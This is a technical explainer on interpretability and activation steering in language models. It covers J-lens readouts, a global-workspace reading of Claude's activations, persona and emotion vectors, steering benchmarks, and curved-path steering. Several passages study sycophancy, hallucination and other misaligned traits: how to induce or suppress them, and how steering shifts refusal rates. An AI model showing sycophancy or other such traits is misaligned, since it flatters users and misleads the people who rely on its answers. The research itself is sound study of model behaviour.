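A J-lens vector exists only for a concept that is a single token. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that the reader has to connect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposes a template lens for longer words. It averages the activations at the end of passages that a word $w$ would naturally continue, subtracts the overall mean, and multiplies by the inverse covariance matrix, much as LEACE does to find the direction along which it reads a concept. A result known as Stein's lemma connects this to the J-lens. If the activations $x$ followed a normal distribution and $g(x)$ were the probability that $w$ comes next, then

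$$\mathbb E[\nabla g(x)]=\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb E\big[g(x)(x-\mu)\big]=P(w)\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu),$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average activation before $w$. The left side is an average derivative, like the one in the J-lens, and the right side needs only averages of activations. Real activations aren't normally distributed, and the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer as the tuned lens does. But it worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens got much worse as words grew longer.

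A readout can list all the right words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing how the model relates them. Some readouts make no sense, and most from the first third of the model are noise. Early layers may contain nothing the model could output as words, or they may contain such content in a form that an average derivative over so many later layers can't capture. Later work found that the readout depends partly on how the network behaves off-manifold.

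### The workspace interpretation

The researchers compare the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory of conscious access. It holds that many specialised brain processes work separately and unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity that they can all read from. The comparison rests partly on the experiments above, in which Claude could report J-space content and use it for various tasks. It also rests on the model's weights, since in the middle layers the next feed-forward network responds to J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as to random directions.

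Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They had questioned whether the J-space has two properties of the human workspace, and the researchers added experiments in response. One property is that information enters abruptly, in an all-or-nothing way. The researchers fed Claude a blend of the embeddings of two countries and varied the proportions. Early activations changed gradually with the proportions, but from 38% of the way through the model, they switched sharply from one country to the other. This result doesn't depend on the J-lens, so it is some of the best evidence that the middle layers work differently.

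The other property is limited capacity. The twenty-five active vectors outnumber the three or four items that people can hold in working memory, but many of the vectors express the same idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, with one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and colleagues still see large differences from the brain. A transformer has no loops within a single pass through its layers, and the J-space shares its neurons with the model's other processing.

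Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long separate three claims in their review. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning, and they find the evidence for it strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream has the structure of a global workspace, including specialised modules that all receive its contents. They consider the evidence for a single stream suggestive but inconclusive. The J-lens selects vectors for their influence on later words, so we would expect them to have large effects inside the model even if each worked through a different mechanism. Separate copies of "France" would be an example of this problem.

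They also distinguish access to information from subjective experience. The results only modestly raise their estimate of the chance that language models have experiences, and they remain highly uncertain. The Anthropic researchers take no position on this question.

In a review that sets aside the comparison with the brain, Nanda considers it well established that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it. Nanda's team reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, so they aren't unique to Claude. For auditing, Nanda expects the J-lens to miss important things and raise false alarms, and would use it mainly to suggest explanations to test with other methods.

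## Steering by adding a fixed vector

Most steering methods add the same vector to the activations for every prompt, without changing the model's weights. This is simpler than a J-lens swap, which exchanges the strengths of two words and so makes a change that depends on the current activation. Adding a fixed vector takes little compute and needs few examples, but it works much better for some concepts than for others, and the same vector can have the intended effect on one prompt and the opposite effect on another.

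### From contrasting prompts to a vector

The standard recipe has four steps:

1. Write pairs of texts that differ in the target concept, such as a cheerful and a gloomy answer to the same question.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the activations at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over the answer.
3. Subtract the average activation for the negative texts from the average for the positive ones. This difference of means is the steering vector $v$.
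4. While the model generates text, add a multiple of $v$ to the activation at that layer:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha v.$$

A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the concept. Researchers usually choose the layer and $\alpha$ by testing them on separate prompts, because too small an $\alpha$ has no effect and too large an $\alpha$ garbles the text.

Here is a case with two pairs and two-dimensional activations.

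| Pair | Cheerful | Gloomy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Average | (2.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 0) |

The steering vector is (2, 0). The second coordinate differs within each pair for reasons unrelated to mood, and these differences cancel. Suppose a new prompt has the activation (0, 1), and the later layers set the log-odds of a cheerful next word to the first coordinate minus the second. Without steering, the log-odds are −1, so the probability of a cheerful word is 27%. With $\alpha=1$, the activation becomes (2, 1) and the probability rises to 73%. With $\alpha=2$ it is 95%, and with $\alpha=-1$ it is 5%.

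The later layers in this example are linear, so the vector shifts the log-odds by $2\alpha$ on every prompt. Layers in real transformers are nonlinear, so adding the same vector can have different effects on different prompts.

### Four early methods

Four methods from 2023 differ mainly in how they find $v$.

| Method | How it finds $v$ | Where it adds $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | Difference between one pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate" | Residual stream |
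| Contrastive activation addition (CAA) | Average difference over many pairs | Residual stream |
| Inference-time intervention | A probe for each attention head, or the difference of means for that head | Heads with the most accurate probes |
| Representation engineering | First principal component of differences between activations | Residual stream, often at several layers |

Activation addition computes its steering vector from a single pair of prompts, so the vector includes every difference between them, even spelling. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages over many pairs so that incidental differences cancel, and it has become the usual baseline.

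Representation engineering uses PCA, which can miss a direction that averaging would find. Suppose the two differences in the table had been (2, 4) and (2, −4). Their average would still be (2, 0), but they vary only along the second axis, so PCA would return (0, 1), which has nothing to do with mood. PCA also doesn't determine the sign of its direction, so one has to set it afterwards by checking which way the positive examples lie.

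### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) automated this method for character traits such as sycophancy, and called the results persona vectors. The method starts with a description of the trait. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), the model then answers questions under instructions that encourage or suppress the trait, and a second model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence. Only answers that pass the thresholds for both scores are used. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations over the two sets of answers.

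Researchers use persona vectors to monitor models as well as steer them. Projecting an activation onto a persona vector measures the trait, which can reveal personality shifts during fine-tuning or help filter out training data that would cause them.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the training of OLMo-3 7B, whose intermediate checkpoints are public. Vectors that could steer the model appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though humour barely emerged by the end. Because activations differ in length between checkpoints, they measured steering strength as a fraction of the average activation's length. Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final base model's vector for the same trait. Different vectors can therefore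 steer the same behaviour, so a vector that works need not be the one direction along which a model represents a trait.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) argues against treating persona vectors as controls that can be adjusted independently. When it combined traits in pairs, some pairs interfered destructively, but only if both were traits that the model expressed through steering rather than by default.

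### Steering during training

A persona vector for an unwanted trait can also be added during fine-tuning, to keep the model from learning that trait. Chen and colleagues call this preventative steering. Suppose a model's activations measure 2 along the sycophancy direction, and fitting sycophantic training texts requires 5. Ordinary training would change the weights to supply the missing 3. If the added vector supplies it instead, the weights need to change less, and the measurement should return to about 2 when the vector is removed after training.

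*Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) extended the method to learning facts and looked for side effects on harmless data. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested it while fine-tuning two Qwen models and a Llama model on sycophantic or hallucinated answers. Without steering, fine-tuning raised trait expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows how much remained at the highest steering strength tested.

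| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Preventative steering removed only part of the trait. Coherence did not fall, and MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength changed. Subtracting the vector at inference time gave trait levels below 6%, but in one case coherence fell to 40%. Tang and colleagues did this on the original models, which had little of the trait to begin with, so the two methods were not tested on the same task. Preventative steering also changed how often the models refused harmful requests. The size of this change depended on the trait, and for sycophancy its direction differed between safety benchmarks. Unchanged general ability is therefore not enough to show that a steering method is safe.

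*VSPO* (2026) uses steering vectors during reinforcement learning to make the model's sampled answers vary more in the target behaviour. Training then reinforces the preferred answers, so that the change in behaviour persists without steering.

### Emotion vectors

The Anthropic study *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories, across 100 topics, about a character who feels it. The researchers averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, from the 50th token of each story onwards, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text, since these could reflect style or topic.

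The vectors respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. When a user reports taking a painkiller and feeling great, changing only the dose from safe to life-threatening raises the "terrified" reading in later layers. The first principal component of the 171 vectors accounts for 26% of their variance, and the second for 15%. For the 45 emotions that people rated in a separate study, the first component correlates at 0.81 with how pleasant the emotion is, and the second at 0.66 with how intense it is. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since simple word embeddings might show the same pattern.

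In one experiment, Claude chose between all pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The reading along the "blissful" vector while Claude processed an activity's name correlated with that activity's score at 0.71, and the reading along the "hostile" vector correlated at −0.74. The researchers then steered half of the activities by adding emotion vectors, scaled to half the length of a typical activation, at the tokens that named them. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. An activity that Claude would otherwise choose half the time would win about 77% of its comparisons with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's reading and the scores without steering predicted the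 effect of steering with that emotion's vector ($r=0.85$).

This is good evidence that Claude's choices depend on these directions, because a measurement made beforehand predicted the size of each effect. It does not show that Claude has a lasting mood, since the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current phrase, and a search for a persistent emotional state in one character found nothing convincing. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the vectors influence sycophancy and other misaligned behaviour, and stress that none of this implies subjective experience.

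### AxBench

Studies of single traits can't tell us whether steering is better than simply asking the model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two for 500 concepts on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Most methods drew on a set of 144 labelled examples per concept. The exceptions were SAEs, which came ready-trained, and prompting, for which another language model wrote an instruction based on the concept. A judge model then rated every steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and was fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

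$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that is all about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question therefore scores nothing. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects concepts in text.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.741 | – |
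| LoRA (a small set of trained weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| PCA of differences (representation engineering) | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| PCA of positive examples | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting clearly outperformed steering. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering. It came close to prompting on the smaller model but not on the larger one, because only prompting improved with model size.

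A linear probe detects concepts as well as the difference of means does (last column), but its steering score is less than half as high. We would expect this if the best direction for reading a concept differs from the best direction for changing it, as in the theory of the causal inner product. Better detection did not improve steering with SAE features either. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose to 0.917 but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

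With every method, increasing the vector's strength involved a trade-off, because the answers always followed the instruction less well. At earlier layers, the concept itself also faded again once the vector became too strong.

### After AxBench

SAEs did poorly partly because of their labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched SAE features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several of the sites, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still worse overall than prompting. Prompting also scored higher than it had in AxBench, so the new concepts were probably easier to express, and the comparison with the old LoRA score makes the features look better than they are. But the gap between features and prompting in the concept score mostly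 closed, which easier concepts alone would not explain.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) replaces the single vector with a subspace, which scores 75–151% higher than the difference of means on AxBench. Prompting still scores higher than the subspace method on AxBench, but the subspace method beats prompting on three other tests, which cover truthfulness, personality and emotion. AxBench may therefore favour prompting, because a prompt can more easily make a model mention a topic than make it answer correctly.

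Better prompting can also erase a steering vector's apparent advantage. Mark Kurzeja and a co-author trained steering vectors that raised the scores of Google's Gemini 1.5 models on a truthfulness test by more than 10%. On the next version of the models, prompting worked much better and the vectors no longer beat it, so they ended the project.

Later benchmarks address gaps in AxBench. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises it for taking its concepts from SAE features, which are often very narrow, and tests behaviour at several levels of detail. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) objects that AxBench measures side effects only by fluency and instruction following. A vector could make a model less truthful and still score well on both.

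### When the contrast pairs disagree

Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that a CAA vector can also move individual prompts in the wrong direction, which average scores don't show. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happens for 30–50% of prompts. Several groups have since looked for geometric measurements that predict such failures.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, started with the contrast pairs themselves. If $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $v$ is their average, the agreement is

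$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\cos(d_i,v).$$

In the worked example, the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.89 with that average. The differences (2, 4) and (2, −4) have the same average, but their cosine with it is 0.45. Both sets therefore give the same vector, and we can't tell from the vector alone that the second set describes two rather different changes.

Braun measured this on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality, using the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Steering was more reliable for sets with higher agreement and for sets whose positive and negative activations were further apart along $v$, relative to their spread. Braun also built vectors from seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, these vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. Behaviours that were hard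 to steer with one type of prompt were usually hard to steer with the others, so changing the wording of the prompts is unlikely to make them much easier to steer.

Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple for some behaviours. For example, researchers first described refusal as one direction and later as a multi-dimensional cone. But low agreement could also come from noisy contrast pairs, and the measurement can't distinguish the two causes.

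### Choosing the layer

Even a consistent vector can fail if one adds it at the wrong layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a check that needs no training. It applies the logit lens at each layer and counts how often the correct next token comes out on top. Billa calls this share $A_{\text{lin}}$. A small nonlinear network, trained to correct the activation before the unembedding, gives a second score, $A_{\text{mlp}}$. The two scores define three cases:

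- If both are low, the model hasn't yet worked out the answer at that layer, and no steering method can be expected to work.
- If only $A_{\text{mlp}}$ is high, the information is present in a form that the unembedding can't read. The difference of means fails, though a nonlinear method might succeed.
- If $A_{\text{lin}}$ is high, the difference of means should work.

Steering is usually applied at middle layers, but in Gemma-2-2B these layers fell into the second case for all five of Billa's main groups of factual prompts. $A_{\text{lin}}$ was zero up to layer 15 of 26, and vectors worked only in late layers. For questions about capitals and countries, $A_{\text{mlp}}$ reached 100% while $A_{\text{lin}}$ never exceeded 28%.

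Billa then compared 24 concepts, each with two possible answers. The highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ for a concept predicted how far steering could raise the probability of the target token, with rank correlations of 0.86–0.91 in five models. In Llama 8B, steering raised the probability of a chosen continent by 77 percentage points. When the concept was whether a number is odd or even, $A_{\text{lin}}$ stayed below 0.05 and steering typically had an effect of less than one point. $A_{\text{lin}}$ values from one model predicted the effect of steering in another almost as well.

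Some of this correlation is nearly guaranteed, because the predictor and the outcome both depend on the unembedding. Adding a direction raises a token's score if the unembedding maps that direction to the token, and $A_{\text{lin}}$ measures whether the concept can be decoded with the unembedding. The result is most useful for facts and other one-word answers. A trait like sycophancy has no single correct token, and persona vectors do work in middle layers.

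A property that can be read from a model's activations can't always be changed by adding a fixed vector. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) trained probes on 12,000 answers from Llama 3.1 8B to medical questions. The probes distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a peak accuracy of 76–82%, but adding the difference between the average right and wrong activations did not correct the errors. A single vector can indicate that an answer is probably wrong, but it doesn't specify the right answer, which differs from question to question.

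### Sharp directions

Azizi and colleagues look for the fault inside the vector. They choose a token $y$ that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for a positive reply, and define a loss that is low when the steered model gives that token a high probability. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector:

$$H=\nabla_v^2\,\mathbb E_x\big[-\log p(y\mid x;\,h+\alpha v)\big].$$

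Its eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues are the sharp directions, along which a small change in $v$ can alter the loss abruptly. Those with the smallest are the flat directions. The fix is to subtract the vector's projection onto the 15 sharpest directions.

A small component of a vector can contribute most of the curvature along it. Suppose the curvature is 1 along the first axis and 100 along the second, and let $v=(0.98,\,0.2)$. The second component holds only 4% of the squared length but contributes about four fifths of the curvature along $v$, which is $0.98^2\times1+0.2^2\times100\approx5$. Removing that component leaves a vector with a cosine of 0.98 to the original and a curvature of 1.

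The real CAA vectors were similar, with 1–5% of their squared length in the sharp directions. Azizi and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, at three layers each, for a total of 36 conditions. They report that steering along only the sharp part reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions, on 53–100% of prompts.

These percentages should be compared with those for random vectors, because the test counts a reversal whenever the target token ends up less likely than its opposite, even if the model already preferred the opposite and steering changed nothing. Random vectors scored 60–86% in most conditions. The sharp part's scores were similar for sentiment, at 60–88%, but reached 99–100% for sycophancy in Llama. The tests on longer texts are more convincing. In those, the sharp part reversed the behaviour in all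 nine sentiment conditions and nine of the ten sycophancy conditions.

Removing the sharp part of the vector improved on plain CAA in all 25 conditions where the models wrote longer texts. At one layer of Mistral, the score for positive sentiment rose from 0.67 to 0.97. In Llama, removing 2.6% of the vector's squared length brought the model's predictions three to four times closer to those of the unsteered model, so the cleaned vector is a much weaker intervention. For sycophancy, where plain CAA had pushed the models the wrong way, any weakening would have looked like an improvement. The sentiment result is harder to explain by weakening alone, unless the original vector was too strong for that layer.

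PCA would not have found the sharp directions, because the 15 directions in which activations vary most overlapped with them no more than a random subspace would. When a contrastive activation addition (CAA) vector steered backwards, removing its sharp part worked better than reversing its sign in eight of ten sycophancy conditions.

### The cylindrical account

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that part of the unreliability of steering is unavoidable. They keep the assumption that every concept has a fixed direction but drop the requirement that these directions be perpendicular, since a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

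Let $v_d$ be the difference between a prompt's activation and an activation that expresses the target concept in fluent text. This difference is the sum of contributions from many overlapping concepts. Each contribution has a part along $v_d$ and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular parts cancel in the sum. The line along $v_d$ is the axis of the prompt's cylinder. The normal plane summarises the perpendicular parts in two dimensions, and is spanned by the target concept's perpendicular part and the main direction of the others.

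A general steering vector comes from other prompts, so it rarely lies exactly on the axis. Its component perpendicular to the axis reinforces the target concept in some sectors of the plane, but in others it mostly strengthens competing concepts and delays the target. Two vectors at the same angle to the axis can therefore have opposite effects.

Gao and colleagues prove that one can't find the good sectors from $v_d$ and the steering vector alone, because different contributions can add up to the same sum. For example, in two dimensions with concept directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), a difference of (3, 4) could be three units of the first concept and four of the second, or five units of the third. The axis is the same in both cases, but the perpendicular parts differ.

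In tests of 100 concepts on Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, shrinking the part of a steering vector perpendicular to the axis made the concept appear only at greater strengths, but also delayed the point at which the text broke down. Steering straight along the axis gave the most stable text. For prompt pairs with the same target concept, the similarity of their difference vectors had almost no correlation with the similarity of the strengths at which the concept first appeared ($r=-0.034$).

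That null result fits the theory, but noisy measurements of when a concept appears would also produce it. Another test is even weaker. Gao and colleagues predict that steerability, the rate at which the concept appears as strength increases, is proportional to $\sin^m\theta\cos^n\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the steering vector and the axis. They choose the exponents to fit the data. The formula can't be exactly right, because it gives zero at $\theta=0$, while under the theory a push along the axis is sufficient.

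### Where the predictions agree and conflict

| Account | What to measure | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Braun | Agreement of the contrast pairs, separation of the two classes | Which behaviours steer reliably |
| Billa | Logit-lens accuracy at each layer | Which concepts steer, and at which layer |
| Azizi and colleagues | Second derivatives of the loss | Which part of a vector to remove |
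| Gao and colleagues | Angle between the vector and each prompt's own difference | Average success, but not success on one prompt |

The first and last accounts are compatible. If the differences between contrast pairs point in different directions, their average makes a large angle with the change each prompt needs. For example, the average of the differences (2, 4) and (2, −4) is 63 degrees from each of them, so most of the push on either prompt would be perpendicular to the change it needs.

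Billa's account and the steering Hessian are harder to reconcile. According to Azizi and colleagues, the first of two terms in the Hessian usually dominates. For a unit direction $u$ it equals

$$\alpha^2\,\mathbb E_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_{j\sim p}\,(Ju)_j\big],$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the token scores and $p$ the model's probabilities. This is the variance, over likely next tokens, of the change in their scores. If it were zero, all those scores would move by the same amount, and the probabilities wouldn't change. A perfectly flat direction thus has almost no immediate effect, while a direction that strongly favours one plausible token over another, which is what Billa recommends, is bound to have some curvature. Sharpness can't be harmful in itself. The sharp directions are probably harmful because their effects differ between prompts, which the average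 curvature doesn't measure.

The Hessian might also avoid the limit that Gao and colleagues proved, since their theorem covers only predictions made from the two vectors. The model's derivatives at a prompt contain further information about how it will respond there. Azizi and colleagues averaged these derivatives over 12 prompts, which is enough to clean a vector but not to predict whether it will work on a new prompt.

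## Steering along curved paths

Adding a fixed vector moves an activation in a straight line. If a concept's activations lie on a curve, such as the weekday circle, much of that line lies off the curve. Several methods from 2026 move activations along the curve instead. The evidence for these methods is strongest for questions with a short, ordered list of possible answers.

### The midpoint of a straight line

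If the seven days are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees, Thursday is at about 154 degrees. For two points an angle $\theta$ apart, the midpoint of the straight line between them is $\cos(\theta/2)$ from the centre. This distance is 0.90 for neighbouring days but only 0.22 for Monday and Thursday. Their midpoint lies in the right direction, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but it is so near the centre that all seven days are roughly equally far away, at distances from 0.81 to 1.22.

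To see the effect on the output, suppose the later layers score each day by taking the dot product of the activation with that day's point and multiplying by 5. A softmax then gives these probabilities:

| Position | Tuesday and Wednesday | Monday and Thursday | Other three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the straight line | 29.2% each | 13.7% each | 14.2% in total |
| Midpoint of the arc | 48.3% each | 1.6% each | 0.05% in total |

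Normalisation probably wouldn't restore the lost radius in a real model, because it rescales the whole activation, and the circle is only a small part of it.

The two paths have the same endpoints. To turn Monday into Thursday, moving the full distance along either path gives the same activation. The choice of path matters for intermediate values and for steering that goes only partway.

### Manifold steering

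Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What is four days after Monday?" Their method, manifold steering, has five steps:

1. Record the activations at layer 28 of 32 and reduce them to 64 dimensions with PCA.
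2. Average the activations of all questions with the same answer, which gives one centroid per day, month, letter or age.
3. Fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined cubic pieces, through the centroids in order. The curve is closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages.
4. Give every point on the curve a coordinate $u$. To move between two values, interpolate their coordinates and convert the result back into an activation with the spline function $s$:

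$$\pi(t)=s\big((1-t)u_0+t\,u_1\big).$$

5. Replace the model's activation with $\pi(t)$ and let the model finish its computation.

The linear baseline also replaces the activation, but interpolates directly between the two centroids. For each pair of values, Wurgaft and colleagues tried 50 points along each path and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts.

They also fitted a curve to the model's normal outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities for the possible answers, plus one entry for all other tokens. They measured distances along this curve with the Hellinger distance,

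$$d_H(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big\|\sqrt p-\sqrt q\big\|,$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. To measure how unnatural a steered path is, they added up the distance from each of its outputs to the nearest point $q$ on the output curve, using $-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$ as the distance.

The table shows both results. The correlations relate distances between activations, measured along the curve or in a straight line, to distances along the output curve.

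| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Distance from natural outputs, manifold steering | Distance from natural outputs, linear steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Manifold steering reduced the distance from natural outputs by a factor of 2.8 on average. Probability moved from one day to the next in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. Near the midpoint of the straight line, unrelated tokens sometimes had more total probability than any single answer. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* gives an example in which steering linearly from Monday to Friday makes the model predict tokens that aren't weekdays.

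The method also works on surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues used the earlier technique of teaching a model an arbitrary layout of words, in this case a 5 × 5 grid, through a long prompt. They fitted a two-dimensional surface to the activations, and moving along one of its coordinates changed the model's vertical position on the grid but barely changed its horizontal position. In the simulated car network described earlier, the curve of positions folds back on itself. Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances between activations.

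### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve, such as a gradual shift from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would produce those outputs. The search covered 32 dimensions and did not use the activation curve. The resulting pullback paths still followed the activation curve more closely than straight lines did, with an $R^2$ of 0.75–0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, against 0.23–0.42 for straight lines. For ages, the values were 0.47 and 0.24.

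All three kinds of path can be described as shortest paths under different measures of length. A metric assigns a matrix $G(h)$ to every activation $h$, and a path $\pi$ then has length

$$L(\pi)=\int_0^1\sqrt{\pi'(t)^\top G(\pi(t))\,\pi'(t)}\;dt.$$

- **Flat metric:** $G=I$ gives ordinary length, so the shortest path is a straight line.
- **Density metric:** $G(h)=I/(\alpha\,p(h)+\beta)$, where $p(h)$ measures how common activations near $h$ are, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Movement through empty regions counts as longer.
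- **Pullback metric:** $G(h)=J^\top g\,J+\epsilon I$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the activation and $g$ measures distance between outputs. A movement is long if it changes the output a lot. The small constant $\epsilon$ gives some length to movements that don't change it.

For example, let $p(h)$ be 1 on a unit circle and 0 elsewhere, with $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$. Lengths off the circle then grow by a factor of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$. The straight line between opposite points has length 6.3, while the arc still has length 3.14, so the shortest path follows the circle.

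### What an ordered path guarantees

Some of these results would occur even in a model whose concepts had no natural order. Suppose a model represented 91 ages by 91 perpendicular vectors of length 1 and always answered with certainty. If we joined the ages in order with straight steps, every step would have length $\sqrt2$ between activations and length 1 between outputs. Distances along the two paths would correlate perfectly because both are proportional to the number of steps, even though all activations would be the same straight-line distance apart. The correlations of 0.999 for letters and ages are therefore weak evidence that activations and outputs share a geometry.

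Under the same model, the ordered path would also do better in the steering test than a straight line, which skips the centroids of the intermediate ages. The ordered path passes through every one of them, so it is bound to produce natural outputs at those points. Running the tests with the values in a scrambled order would show how much of the advantage comes from the path's design.

For weekdays, there is better evidence that the order is real. Gupta and colleagues checked that the shortest closed route through the seven centroids visits the days in calendar order, which is one of 360 possible routes. It's less clear that the smooth curve matters. In the idealised circle, a path of straight steps from one day to the next would stay at least 0.90 of the radius from the centre, so it might work almost as well as a spline. And a point between two weekdays needn't represent anything meaningful,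 as their earlier experiments on times of day showed.

Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that coordinates on fitted curves could help with the nonlinear representation dilemma. But the researcher still chooses the order in which the curve visits the centroids, so the method leaves them some freedom. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they steered only the answer, not an intermediate quantity the model uses to reach it.

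### Steering a model's estimate of a distribution

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a case where intermediate values do have a clear meaning. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a curve, and those for different standard deviations formed another.

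They then steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700, while trying to keep the standard deviation at 100. Adding the difference between the two average activations raised the mean, but the distribution was much too wide by the time the mean reached 500. Moving along a spline through the averages raised the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100. This result is more convincing than the weekday one, because we know exactly what the output for a mean of 500 should look like, and the model produces it when given suitable numbers.

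But the model also produces wide distributions without steering. When the numbers in the prompt suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the model's mean adjusted quickly, while its standard deviation rose and took about 300 tokens to settle. So the model itself leaves the curve of constant standard deviation when the evidence changes. Steering along that curve is right only if the aim is to change only the mean.

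Sarfati and colleagues also trained a family of linear probes, one for each mean. Steering along the difference between the probes for 700 and 300 again made the distribution too wide. Changing the direction gradually, by interpolating between neighbouring probes, kept the standard deviation steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

An independent reproduction in May 2026, using the same model and task, confirmed the curves and the main steering result, the difference between straight and curved steering. It did not reproduce the reported degree of match between interpolated and trained probes, even with the original code. A reported drop in the dimension of the probe family at the last layer disappeared with a different training algorithm.

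### Dual steering

One can also use curved paths when the concept itself has a straight direction. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, start from the final activation $\lambda$, which gives word $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\cdot\gamma(y)}$. They describe the same prediction by a second set of coordinates, the average unembedding vector under the model's current probabilities:

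$$\phi(\lambda)=\sum_y P(y\mid\lambda)\,\gamma(y).$$

There are two ways to interpolate between two predictions. A straight line in $\lambda$ takes a geometric mean of the two sets of probabilities, which favours words that are probable in both predictions. A straight line in $\phi$ comes as close as the model can to an ordinary average, which keeps words that are probable in either.

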